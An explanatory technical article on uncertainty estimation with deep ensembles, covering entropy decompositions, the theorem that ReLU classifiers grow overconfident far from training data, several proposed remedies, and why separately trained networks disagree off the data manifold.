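# Uncertainty far from training data: why neural network ensembles disagree there, and how methods that increase their diversity are tested

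## Predictive uncertainty and how an ensemble expresses it

A neural network classifier assigns a probability to each answer on a list that its designers fixed before training. For a classifier trained on images of handwritten digits, the list has ten entries. Given an image of the letter A, the network still produces ten probabilities that add up to 1, because it has no eleventh output for "none of these". The network's predictive uncertainty at an input is how widely it spreads probability across the answers. Ideally, it spreads probability widely for the letter and concentrates it on one answer for a clear digit.

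A single network often falls well short of that. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that a digit classifier gave its top digit an average probability of 92% on typeface letters and 91% on random noise. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) tested another network and got 82% on handwritten letters, compared with 99% on real digits. One popular response is to train several networks and measure how far their predictions differ. The group is called an ensemble, and each network is a member.

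### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Most possible inputs look nothing like the training data. For example, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point with 784 coordinates, and nearly all such points look like television static. Realistic digits occupy a thin region called the data manifold. Hein and colleagues reason that an image of uniformly random pixels has a zero or nearly zero chance of landing on it.

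*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of out-of-distribution (OOD) input. The first belongs to a new category, such as a bicycle for a system that never trained on bicycles. The second belongs to a trained category but looks different, such as a familiar street at night. Near shift refers to the second kind, while far shift covers inputs that belong to no trained class or lie far from the training data.

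Benchmarks use similar terms with different meanings. In the convention that *COOkeD* (2025) describes, "near-OOD" and "far-OOD" images both show new classes, and the far ones also differ in style. Images that differ only in appearance count as in-distribution because the classifier should still get them right. The benchmark suite *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) has a "full-spectrum" test that includes such images on the in-distribution side. A published near-OOD score therefore measures detection of new classes and gives no direct information about near shift.

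How far an input can lie from the training data also depends on the problem. A regression model that takes physical measurements may accept any real numbers, so its inputs can lie arbitrarily far from the data. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, which confines every image of d pixels to the box $[0,1]^d$. With 784 pixels, no two images can be more than $\sqrt{784} = 28$ units apart. Hein and colleagues concede that, because of this bound, their theorem about inputs moving off to infinity does not directly apply to images.

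### The deep ensemble recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out a procedure that has changed little since. They reported uncertainty estimates as good as or better than those of the approximate Bayesian networks of the time. A decade later the survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still treats it as the gold standard. The steps are these:

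1. Choose a network whose output is a probability distribution, and train it with a proper scoring rule. This is a score whose expected value is best only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The usual cross-entropy loss for classifiers qualifies.
2. Make M copies with different random starting weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
3. Train every copy on the whole training set, separately from the others, with the examples in random order.
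4. Optionally, add adversarial examples: copies of the training inputs, each shifted by about 1% of the input range in the direction that raises the loss, with the label unchanged. This smooths the predictions around the data.
5. Average the members' predictive distributions with equal weights.

Nothing in this list explicitly encourages the members to differ, so any difference between them comes from the starting weights and the order of the examples. Older ensemble methods such as random forests often train each member on its own random resample of the data, which is called bagging. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried bagging and got worse results. They point out that a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training points.

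For classification, step 5 means averaging probabilities. If member m gives class y the probability $p_m(y \mid x)$ at input x, the ensemble's probability $p(y \mid x)$ is the sum of the M members' values divided by M. Two members that give a class 0.9 and 0.5, for example, produce an ensemble probability of 0.7.

Gillis and Trappenberg note that averaging the networks' raw scores, instead of the probabilities computed from them, would give a different answer with a different level of confidence.

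Regression takes a little more work. An ordinary regression network outputs one number and has no way to express doubt. The recipe adds a second output, so that each member predicts a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$. It trains both by minimising

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

The first term penalizes large predicted variances, and the second penalizes errors in inverse proportion to the predicted variance. The loss is lowest when the predicted variance matches the typical squared error at that input.

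Each member now predicts a bell curve, and the ensemble is an equal mixture of M bell curves. Its mean $\mu_*$ is the average of the members' means. Its variance is the expected square of the outcome minus the square of the mean, and member m contributes $\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2$ to the expected square. So

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2) - \mu_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

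The last step holds because the average of the squared means, minus the square of their average, is the variance of the means. The total variance therefore equals the average predicted variance plus the variance of the members' means. If two members predict means of 2 and 6, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble's mean is 4 and its variance is 1 + 4 = 5. If both members had predicted a mean of 4, the ensemble's variance would be 1.

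For convenience, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then replace the mixture with a single bell curve of the same mean and variance. In this example the curve peaks at 4, a value that is rather unlikely under both members' predictions. Many practical ensembles also drop the variance output, leaving only the variance of the means. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks used in place of engineering simulations, warns against reading that variance as total uncertainty or as a calibrated error bar.

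### Entropy and mutual information

Class labels have no variance in the ordinary sense, so classification needs another measure of spread. The standard one is entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and log K when K classes are equally likely, which for ten digits is about 2.30 with natural logarithms. The choice between variance and entropy can be based on the loss that a decision-maker faces. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) derive both measures this way in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. Variance is the expected squared error of the best possible guess at a number, and entropy is the expected log loss of the best possible stated probabilities.

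Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged distribution. Like the regression variance, it splits into two parts:

predictive entropy = average entropy of the members + mutual information

This equation defines mutual information as the difference between the other two quantities. Suppose someone picks a member at random and draws a label from its prediction. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes the mutual information as the information that the label and the identity of the member carry about each other. If all members give the same probabilities, knowing which one produced the label doesn't help to guess it, and the mutual information is zero. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write the same quantity as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each member's prediction and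 the ensemble's. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

Two members and two classes are enough to show why the split matters.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

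The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in every row, so predictive entropy is the same for all of them. In the first row, both members give the two classes roughly equal probability. In the second, each member is nearly certain of a different class. Engineers who use entropy to choose which examples to send for labelling therefore spend part of the labelling budget on inputs that are simply noisy, as Gillis and Trappenberg point out.

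The third row shows a weakness of mutual information. The members favour opposite classes, yet the score is close to zero because neither is confident. As Xia and Bouganis point out, the members have to disagree confidently for the score to be high. The score can also be low when the members make the same mistake. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ranked letters by how much the members of a digit ensemble disagreed, the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

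### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Most of the literature calls the average member entropy (in regression, the average predicted variance) aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to noise in the outcome itself. It calls the mutual information (in regression, the variance of the means) epistemic uncertainty, which is due to the model's lack of knowledge. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces "aleatoric" to the Latin for dice and "epistemic" to the Greek for knowledge. For a digit classifier, a smudge that could be a 1 or a 7 causes aleatoric uncertainty, which more examples of the same kind will not reduce, while an image of a letter causes epistemic uncertainty.

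Researchers also use this vocabulary well beyond image classifiers. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models, which predict the next token (a word or word fragment). For a calibrated model, the epistemic part of the loss is the information about the next token that the model fails to capture from the preceding text.

The border between the two kinds of uncertainty is not fixed, though. Someone who knew the exact physical state of a tossed coin could predict the result better than chance, even though a coin toss is the textbook example of chance. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an additional feature can likewise reduce uncertainty that had seemed irreducible. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore call the division a modelling convention.

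Researchers disagree more fundamentally about what "epistemic" should mean. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a model that has narrowed the possibilities to two, one giving an event probability 0 and the other probability 1. This is the extreme case of the table's second row. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement must call it maximal. Others count the remaining candidate models and call it close to zero, since there are only two. A third group measures the density of training data near the input, which the example does not specify.

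Bickford Smith and colleagues object that the mutual information is only an estimate, sometimes a very poor one, of what people want to know, which is how much the predictive entropy would fall with unlimited further data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, goes further and proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty and the usual measure of it cannot both hold in general.

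The aleatoric and epistemic estimates can also be hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across methods that included deep ensembles. The supposedly aleatoric estimate was about as good at detecting OOD inputs as the epistemic one. Mutual information is still a valid measure of how far the members differ, but the claim that it also measures ignorance needs separate evidence.

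### Scoring a detector

One way to collect such evidence is to reject every input whose uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. The result depends on the threshold, so researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which covers all thresholds. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret the AUROC as the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random in-distribution input. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

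Suppose three digits score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two letters score 0.4 and 0.9. The letter scores higher than the digit in five of the six possible pairs. The exception is the pair where the letter scores 0.4 and the digit scores 0.6. So the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had an average confidence of 92% on letters but reached an AUROC of 0.85, because real digits usually received even higher confidence. A good AUROC is therefore no evidence that the probabilities are sensible. AUROC also does not account for how rare OOD inputs are. If one input in a thousand is a letter, a detector that catches 90% of letters and flags 5% of digits raises more than fifty false alarms for each letter it finds.

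### Gaussian processes in outline

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* observes that ensemble disagreement does not explicitly compare a new input with the training inputs. Gaussian processes, which much of the theory of ensembles draws on, do make this comparison.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its main ingredient is a kernel $k(x,x')$, a formula that states how similar the outputs at two inputs should be before anyone has seen data. A common choice is $k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/(2\ell^2)}$. It equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate, at a rate set by the length scale $\ell$. The prior variance at x, meaning the uncertainty before any data, is $k(x,x)$. Training data reduce it to the posterior variance:

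$$v(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top A^{-1} k_x$$

The vector $k_x$ holds the kernel values between x and each training input. The matrix A holds the kernel values among the training inputs, with the variance of any observation noise added on its diagonal. The posterior variance is the prior variance minus the part the training points explain. An input that resembles none of them has a $k_x$ near zero, so it keeps almost all its prior variance.

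With a single noise-free training point at 0, the posterior variance at x reduces to $1 - e^{-x^2/\ell^2}$. For $\ell = 1$ the variance is 0 at the training point, 0.63 at x = 1 and 0.9999 at x = 3. For $\ell = 10$ it is only 0.09 at x = 3. The input x = 3 is equally far from the data in both cases, so the variance differs only because of the kernel's length scale $\ell$. The variance does not depend on the observed output.

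Kirsch outlines how theory connects the predictions of neural networks trained by gradient descent to those of a Gaussian process as the networks become very wide. The network's architecture determines the Gaussian process's kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, which describes how each training step changes the network's outputs.

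## What a single network predicts far from its training data

A Gaussian process with the kernel above is almost as uncertain far from its data as it was before it had any data. Most neural network classifiers instead become confident there. Hein and colleagues proved that a large family of them become almost certain of a single class as the input moves away in nearly any direction. The proof uses only the shape of the function the network computes, so it holds for any training data.

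### ReLU networks are piecewise affine

These networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The other operations multiply by weights and add constants. A network with one input and two hidden units might compute

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x-1)$$

Below 0, both units output zero, so f(x) = 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is active, so f(x) = x. Above 1, both are active, so f(x) = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. The graph has three straight pieces, and the last one continues forever.

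Larger networks work the same way. For a given set of active hidden units, each ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or 0, so the whole network reduces to one affine map, $f(x) = Vx + a$, where V is a matrix and a is a vector. The inputs that activate the same units form a linear region. Each hidden unit adds one linear inequality to the region's definition, so the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. N hidden units have at most $2^N$ on-off patterns, so there are finitely many regions. Convolutional layers, residual connections, and average and max pooling preserve this structure.

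For an input x, the point tx moves along a ray from the origin as the number t grows, crossing from region to region. It can't return to a region it has left, because each region is convex and would also contain every point in between. Since there are finitely many regions, the point eventually stays in one of them.

### The high-confidence theorem

A classifier's raw outputs, one for each class, are its logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

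$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

Theorem 3.1 of Hein and colleagues has one condition: in no linear region may the matrix V have two identical rows. Then for almost every input x there is a class k with

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} p_k(tx) = 1$$

Each row of V holds the slopes of one class's logit. If two rows were identical, the difference between those two logits would be constant throughout the region, so neither could grow relative to the other. The paper describes the requirement that no two rows be identical as very weak, and notes that it is hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it unless the network's output is constant.

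The proof takes three steps:

1. For large enough t, the point tx stays in one region. There the logit of class k is $t\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the k-th row of V. It is a straight line in t.
2. Let k* be the class whose line has the steepest upward slope $v_k \cdot x$. Because the rows differ, two slopes can tie only when x lies on one particular hyperplane. Such inputs have zero volume, hence "almost every".
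3. Divide the top and bottom of the softmax by the exponential of the winning logit:

$$p_{k^*}(tx) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{-t\,(v_{k^*} - v_l)\cdot x \,+\, a_l - a_{k^*}}}$$

Every exponent falls towards minus infinity as t grows. The sum vanishes, and the probability goes to 1.

Suppose the logits of two classes differ by 0.4t at position t along some ray. The confidence is $1/(1+e^{-0.4t})$, which rises from 0.982 at t = 10 to 0.9997 at t = 20, although the input has become no more informative.

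Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfident classifiers, divides all logits by a constant T that engineers choose on held-out data. It cannot prevent high confidence far from the training data. With T = 5, the gap in the example becomes 0.08t, and the confidence reaches 0.982 at t = 50 instead of t = 10. For any finite T, the confidence still reaches that level at a large enough t. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, because these inputs have the highest confidence.

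In practice, the distance at which a network becomes highly confident can be quite short. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) and 28.1 for SVHN (photographed house numbers).

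Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved a version of the theorem in which only one input feature grows and the others stay fixed. It requires that V has no zero entries in the final region and that the growing feature has a different slope for each class. The single-feature case matters for tables of patient records, where one measurement in the wrong unit could push a single column far out of range. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the analysis to time, in models that forecast a disease score from a brain scan and a date. It reports that predictions reach their limiting distribution at practical horizons, such as a few years past the time points supplied to the model.

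### A classifier that does become uncertain

The softmax itself is not to blame, as a different kind of network shows. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its logits from the distances between the input and the training inputs $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$$

Far from all training inputs every exponential is close to zero. So every logit is close to zero, and the softmax of equal logits is uniform. Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues says how far is far enough. Write A for the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes, and r for the distance to the nearest training input. If

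$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}$$

then every class has a probability within ε of 1/K. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, all ten probabilities lie between 9% and 11% at any input more than about 2.2 units from the data. The authors regarded a similar guarantee for some class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

### Regression networks continue in a straight line

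A regression network has no softmax, so its output follows a straight line once the input reaches the last region. The finite number of regions guarantees only that this happens eventually, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that it happens quickly. They proved that the slope of a very wide two-layer network along a ray comes within ε of its final value at a distance proportional to 1/ε. In their experiments with ordinary networks, a straight line fitted the predictions just outside the training range with an R² above 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit).

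Whether the line is correct depends on the target function. Xu and colleagues proved that the same kind of wide network learns a linear function correctly everywhere if it has enough training data covering all directions from the origin. It extrapolates most curved functions incorrectly. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network trained on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Beyond 3, the network roughly follows the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36.

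A network's behavior far from its training data depends on its activation function. In the same experiment, the output of a network of sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. With GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that is standard in transformers, the output grew without limit on both sides. A single GELU unit grows on one side only, but 14 of 15 trained networks contained units facing both ways.

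If each member m of a regression ensemble predicts $a_m + b_m t$ along a ray, the variance of the members' means grows like t² times the variance of their slopes. For example, two members with slopes of 1.0 and 1.2 and the same intercept differ by 2 at t = 10 and by 20 at t = 100. The ensemble therefore becomes more uncertain with distance, provided that the slopes differ.

### A classification ensemble ends in a vote

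Classification ensembles have no such luck. The following is a derivation from the theorem of Hein and colleagues, which itself concerns single networks.

Take M members that all satisfy the condition on V, and follow the same ray for each. Every member's probability for one class goes to 1. The members may settle on different classes, for reasons that belong to the next section. Their averaged prediction therefore approaches the share of votes that each class receives. If three of five members settle on "cat" and two on "truck", the ensemble ends at 60% cat and 40% truck, and its predictive entropy is

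$$-0.6\log 0.6 - 0.4\log 0.4 = 0.673$$

With five members and ten classes, there are only seven values at which the entropy can end up:

| How the five votes split | Limit of predictive entropy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.500 |
| 3–2 | 0.673 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.950 |
| 2–2–1 | 1.055 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 1.332 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 1.609 |

The votes of M members can cover at most min(M, K) of the K classes, and the entropy of a distribution over n classes is at most log n, so the limiting entropy is at most log min(M, K). With five members and ten classes, the maximum is log 5 = 1.609, reached when five classes have 20% each and the other five have none. This is below the 2.303 of a uniform prediction over all ten classes. If all members vote for the same class, the ensemble is exactly as certain as one network.

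Mutual information offers no way out. Each member's own entropy goes to zero, so mutual information and predictive entropy approach the same limit.

Once the votes have settled, moving further from the training data no longer changes the entropy. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) defines an uncertainty estimate as distance-aware if it rises steadily with distance from the training data, and tests this by counting the sampled directions in which it does. The entropy of a settled vote does not meet this definition.

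In the closest published result, Ulmer and Cinà proved that maximum probability, the variance of the class probabilities, predictive entropy and mutual information converge to fixed values as one feature grows, for both single networks and ensembles. They did not calculate these values, and left open how they depend on the diversity of the ensemble's members. Their proof again assumes matrices without zero entries. On a two-dimensional toy problem, 6.3% of the plotted points violated that assumption for a single network, all in one outer region. An ensemble trained with a procedure that encourages diversity also showed fewer large areas of constant uncertainty than an ordinary ensemble.

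### Images cannot move off to infinity

This analysis applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but images must stay inside the box $[0,1]^d$. An image whose brightest pixel is 0.5 leaves the box once it is scaled by t > 2. At that point, the ray may still be crossing regions, or the logit gap may still be small.

Results inside the box are mixed. On blurred noise images with their contrast stretched back to the full range, the standard MNIST network of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of only 46%, but the standard CIFAR-10 network had 83%. When they searched near each noise image for the most confident variant, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, the average rose to 100% on every dataset. The theorem's recipe also finds overconfident images very reliably inside the box. When they clipped the scaled-up noise from their earlier test back into the box, at least 98.7% of the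 clipped images still had a confidence above 95%.

### Training for low confidence on noise

The most direct remedy is to show the network noise during training and penalize confidence there. Hein and colleagues tried this in two versions. In confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), half of each training batch is noise, and the loss includes the log of the highest class probability on it. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) first searches within 0.3 of each noise image for the point of highest confidence and applies the penalty there. These are the average confidences on CIFAR-10 networks:

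| Test images | Standard | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (in-distribution) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of other classes (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Worst case near noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

ACET did not reduce accuracy, with a test error of 8.44% against 8.87% for the standard network. As the CEDA column shows, the plain version makes the network completely uncertain on noise but leaves it almost fully confident a short distance away. ACET fixes that and also helps considerably on house numbers. Neither method helps on photographs of other classes, which look much more like the training data than noise does. The confidence of MNIST networks on handwritten letters likewise fell only from 82% to 75%.

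The theorem rules out a guarantee of low confidence far from the training data for either method, because the networks still use ReLU. When noise was scaled up again, the CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence at a median factor of 45.3 with ACET, compared with 8.1 without it. For CIFAR-100, the factor was 9.9 with and without ACET. When the scaled images were clipped back to the valid pixel range, ACET cut the share of overconfident images to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 but only to 50.2% on house numbers.

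### An extra class that wins far away

A network can also have an additional output for "none of these". As an ordinary output it would be just another straight line along the ray, and one of the real classes might well have a steeper one. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, get around this by squaring. Let G(x) be the vector of features that enters the last layer. The logits of the real classes are linear in G, as usual. The logit of the extra class is

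$$z_{K+1}(x) = w \cdot G(x)^2 + b$$

Each feature is squared separately, and all the weights in w must be positive. If the features grow in proportion to t, the logits of the real classes grow like t and the logit of the extra class grows like t². The paper proves that no real class can then approach a probability of 1, whatever the architecture. For ReLU networks, it also proves, under a condition like that of the original theorem, that the extra class ends up with the highest probability along almost every ray.

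PreLoad guarantees that its extra class eventually has the largest logit, but not how far from the training data this happens. If a real class has a logit of 5g and the extra class has a logit of 0.01g², where g is the size of a feature, the real class has the larger logit until g = 500. PreLoad therefore also trains the extra class on 300,000 unrelated images.

Rashid and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of in-distribution images, then measured what share of OOD inputs it also accepted. On noise multiplied by 10,000, standard networks accepted more than 99% and PreLoad accepted none, on all five datasets. Networks with an extra class but no squared features accepted 20% for CIFAR-10 and 80% for house numbers, with large differences between runs. On more ordinary OOD tests for CIFAR-10, including other image datasets and unscaled noise, the standard network accepted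 51.1%, PreLoad 6.0% and the version without squared features 5.7%. Squaring the features solves the problem far from the training data, but the improvement on ordinary test images evidently comes from training on the additional images.

*ContraMap* (2026) applies the extra-class idea to maps of a robot's surroundings. It trains the extra class on noise spread broadly over the input space. At each point, an ideal classifier would give this class a probability equal to the share of noise among the training examples there, which rises as real data become scarce. This argument assumes a well-trained classifier, so it gives little reason to expect the same behavior outside the area the noise covers.

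Another approach estimates how densely the training data fill the space of features, and treats low density as a lack of evidence. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts how single cells respond to interventions, relies on a theorem from an earlier method, NatPN. Under this theorem, if the rows of V are independent, the features of a ReLU network grow without bound along almost any ray, and the density falls to zero. The guarantee depends on the same linear growth that makes a softmax classifier overconfident far from the training data. However, a guarantee far from the data is a poor guide to performance closer to it. In tests by Rashid and colleagues, a density method accepted none of the far-away noise but accepted 38.0% of the ordinary OOD inputs for CIFAR-10.

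### Uncertain weights in the last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, leave the trained network as it is and treat its last-layer weights as uncertain. They put a Gaussian distribution around the trained values, wide in directions where a change of weights barely affects the training loss. With two classes, the logit at x then has a mean m and a variance v, and the probability of the first class is approximately

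$$p(x) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Along a ray, m grows like t and v like t², so the fraction levels off. If the earlier gap of 0.4t has a standard deviation of 0.3t, the confidence is 0.867 at t = 10, 0.887 at t = 20 and never more than 0.894. This limit approximates the earlier vote with infinitely many voters. About 91% of the weight settings in this Gaussian favour the first class, and the small difference from 0.894 comes from the approximation.

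The authors proved that the limit is at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\pi \lambda_{\min}/8}}\right)$$

where μ is the vector of trained last-layer weights and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the Gaussian's variance in its narrowest direction. The bound is always below 1, but nothing keeps it near one half. Since the fraction has the same sign as m, the predicted class never changes, and neither does the accuracy.

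With two CIFAR-10 classes and noise multiplied by 100, average confidence fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, while temperature scaling left it at 97.6%. The drawback was that confidence on real test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%. The proof covers only two classes, and the results with ten were uneven. On noise multiplied by 2,000, confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4% for the CIFAR-10 network, but only from 100.0% to 99.9% for the MNIST network. A Gaussian over the weights of all layers lowered the MNIST network's confidence to 55.6%, but required much more computation.

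A follow-up by the same three authors, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), explains that a variance growing like t² grows too slowly for the prediction to reach 1/K. It adds a Gaussian process whose variance is negligible near the data and grows like t³. The fraction in the formula then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, and the prediction tends to exactly 1/K for any number of classes. The proof relies on the same kind of approximation. The addition needs no retraining. Tuned with noise images and applied to hidden layers as well, it reduced the share of accepted OOD images from 24.8% to 3.6% for MNIST and from 29.8% to 24.2% for CIFAR-10.

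### Networks with bounded outputs

Many modern architectures contain layer normalization, which shifts and rescales a layer's values to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Rashid and colleagues point out that all later values, including the logits, remain bounded, so the network's confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 1 as the input grows. This protection is weak if the bound is high, since a logit gap of 8 already gives a confidence of 0.9997.

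The effect is larger for regression. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) analysed infinitely wide networks, averaging their predictions over random starting weights. They proved that a single layer normalization anywhere in the network keeps the average prediction within a fixed bound, however far the input is from the training data. Without it, some training sets make the average prediction grow without limit as the input moves farther away. The result depends on training by gradient descent, because some weight settings that fit the data equally well give arbitrarily large outputs even with normalization.

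Ziomek and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on small proteins and tested them on larger ones. Networks with layer normalization reached an R² of 0.50 on the larger proteins, compared with 0.31 for those without. They add that a bounded prediction can still be wrong, for instance where the true trend keeps rising. If every member of an ensemble has bounded output, the difference between any two members is also bounded, so their disagreement can't keep growing with distance from the training data as it does when members extrapolate along straight lines with different slopes.

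The predictions of large networks may flatten out for other reasons. Rocha and colleagues discuss experiments by Kang and co-workers on eight datasets, in which the predictions of networks with high-dimensional inputs drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. The constant was close to the single answer that minimizes the average training loss. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, this is the class frequencies in the training data, which are uniform if the classes are balanced. For regression with squared error, it is the average training output. Rocha and colleagues consider this drift in some respects more dangerous than predicting extreme values, because a plausible mid-range number arouses less suspicion.

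## Why separately trained networks disagree away from the data

Far from the data, regression networks that extrapolate in straight lines disagree only if their slopes differ, and classifiers disagree only if they settle on different classes. Every member of a deep ensemble trains on the same examples with the same loss, so these differences must come from what the examples leave undetermined. For a linear model, we can calculate exactly what the data leave undetermined.

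### Directions that gradient descent never changes

A linear model predicts $f(x) = w \cdot x$, where the vector $w$ holds $d$ weights. If there are fewer than $d$ training inputs and their outputs contain no noise, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. The one that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts.

With squared error, each training input contributes a multiple of itself to the gradient. Every update is therefore a combination of the training inputs, and the weights never move in a direction perpendicular to all of them. In those directions, the trained weights equal the starting weights. Let P be the projection onto the untouched directions, and let each member draw its starting weights from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation α. The trained weights are $Pw_0$ plus a part that the data fix, which is the same for every member. The prediction at x thus varies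 between members only through $(Px) \cdot w_0$. Theorem 6 of Young gives the resulting variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \alpha^2 \|Px\|^2$$

In one example, each ensemble member is a linear model with two weights, trained on a single input, (1, 0), with output y. Gradient descent moves the first weight to y and leaves the second at its initial value, which has variance α² across members. At the query (1, 3), a member predicts y plus three times its second weight, so the variance of the predictions is 9α². At (10, 0), every member predicts 10y and the variance is zero, although this query is 9 units from the training input and (1, 3) is only 3 units away. Disagreement in a linear model depends only on how far the query extends in directions that the data do not cover. The agreement at (10, 0) is justified if the true function is linear. If the function curves, all members make the same error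 and the variance is still zero.

When the training inputs span all d directions, P is zero and the members agree everywhere. Members can therefore disagree in this model only when it has more weights than the data can determine. Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 members, each with 60 weights and 20 training points, which leaves 40 directions that the training inputs do not span. The formula's median relative error was 1.9% over two and a half orders of magnitude in α.

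The formula closely resembles the Bayesian one. If the true weights come from a Gaussian with standard deviation τ, the exact posterior variance at x is $\tau^2\|Px\|^2$. The ensemble's variance changes with x in the same way, but it is (α/τ)² times the exact value. An engineer chooses α so that training goes well, whereas τ describes how large the true weights are likely to be, so the two need not be equal. If α is ten times τ, the ensemble's variance is a hundred times too large.

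Young concludes that disagreement reflects the training procedure rather than the model's uncertainty, and proves that in a different training regime the disagreement can vanish while the uncertainty remains. The linear result supports this conclusion better for the size of the disagreement than for where it occurs, because P depends only on the training inputs. Multiplying all disagreements by the same constant changes the error bars but not the AUROC.

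### Very wide networks are linear in their weights

A neural network is not linear in its input, but a very wide one is almost linear in its weights throughout training. With so many weights available, each has to move only slightly for the network to fit the data. A first-order expansion around the starting weights $\theta_0$ then describes the network well:

$$f(x,\theta) \approx f(x,\theta_0) + \nabla f(x,\theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

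This is a linear model in which the gradient $\nabla f(x,\theta_0)$ takes the place of the input. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of two such gradients, $\Theta(x,x') = \nabla f(x,\theta_0) \cdot \nabla f(x',\theta_0)$. It measures how much a training step on x' changes the output at x. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, the kernel is the same for every random initialization and stays constant during training.

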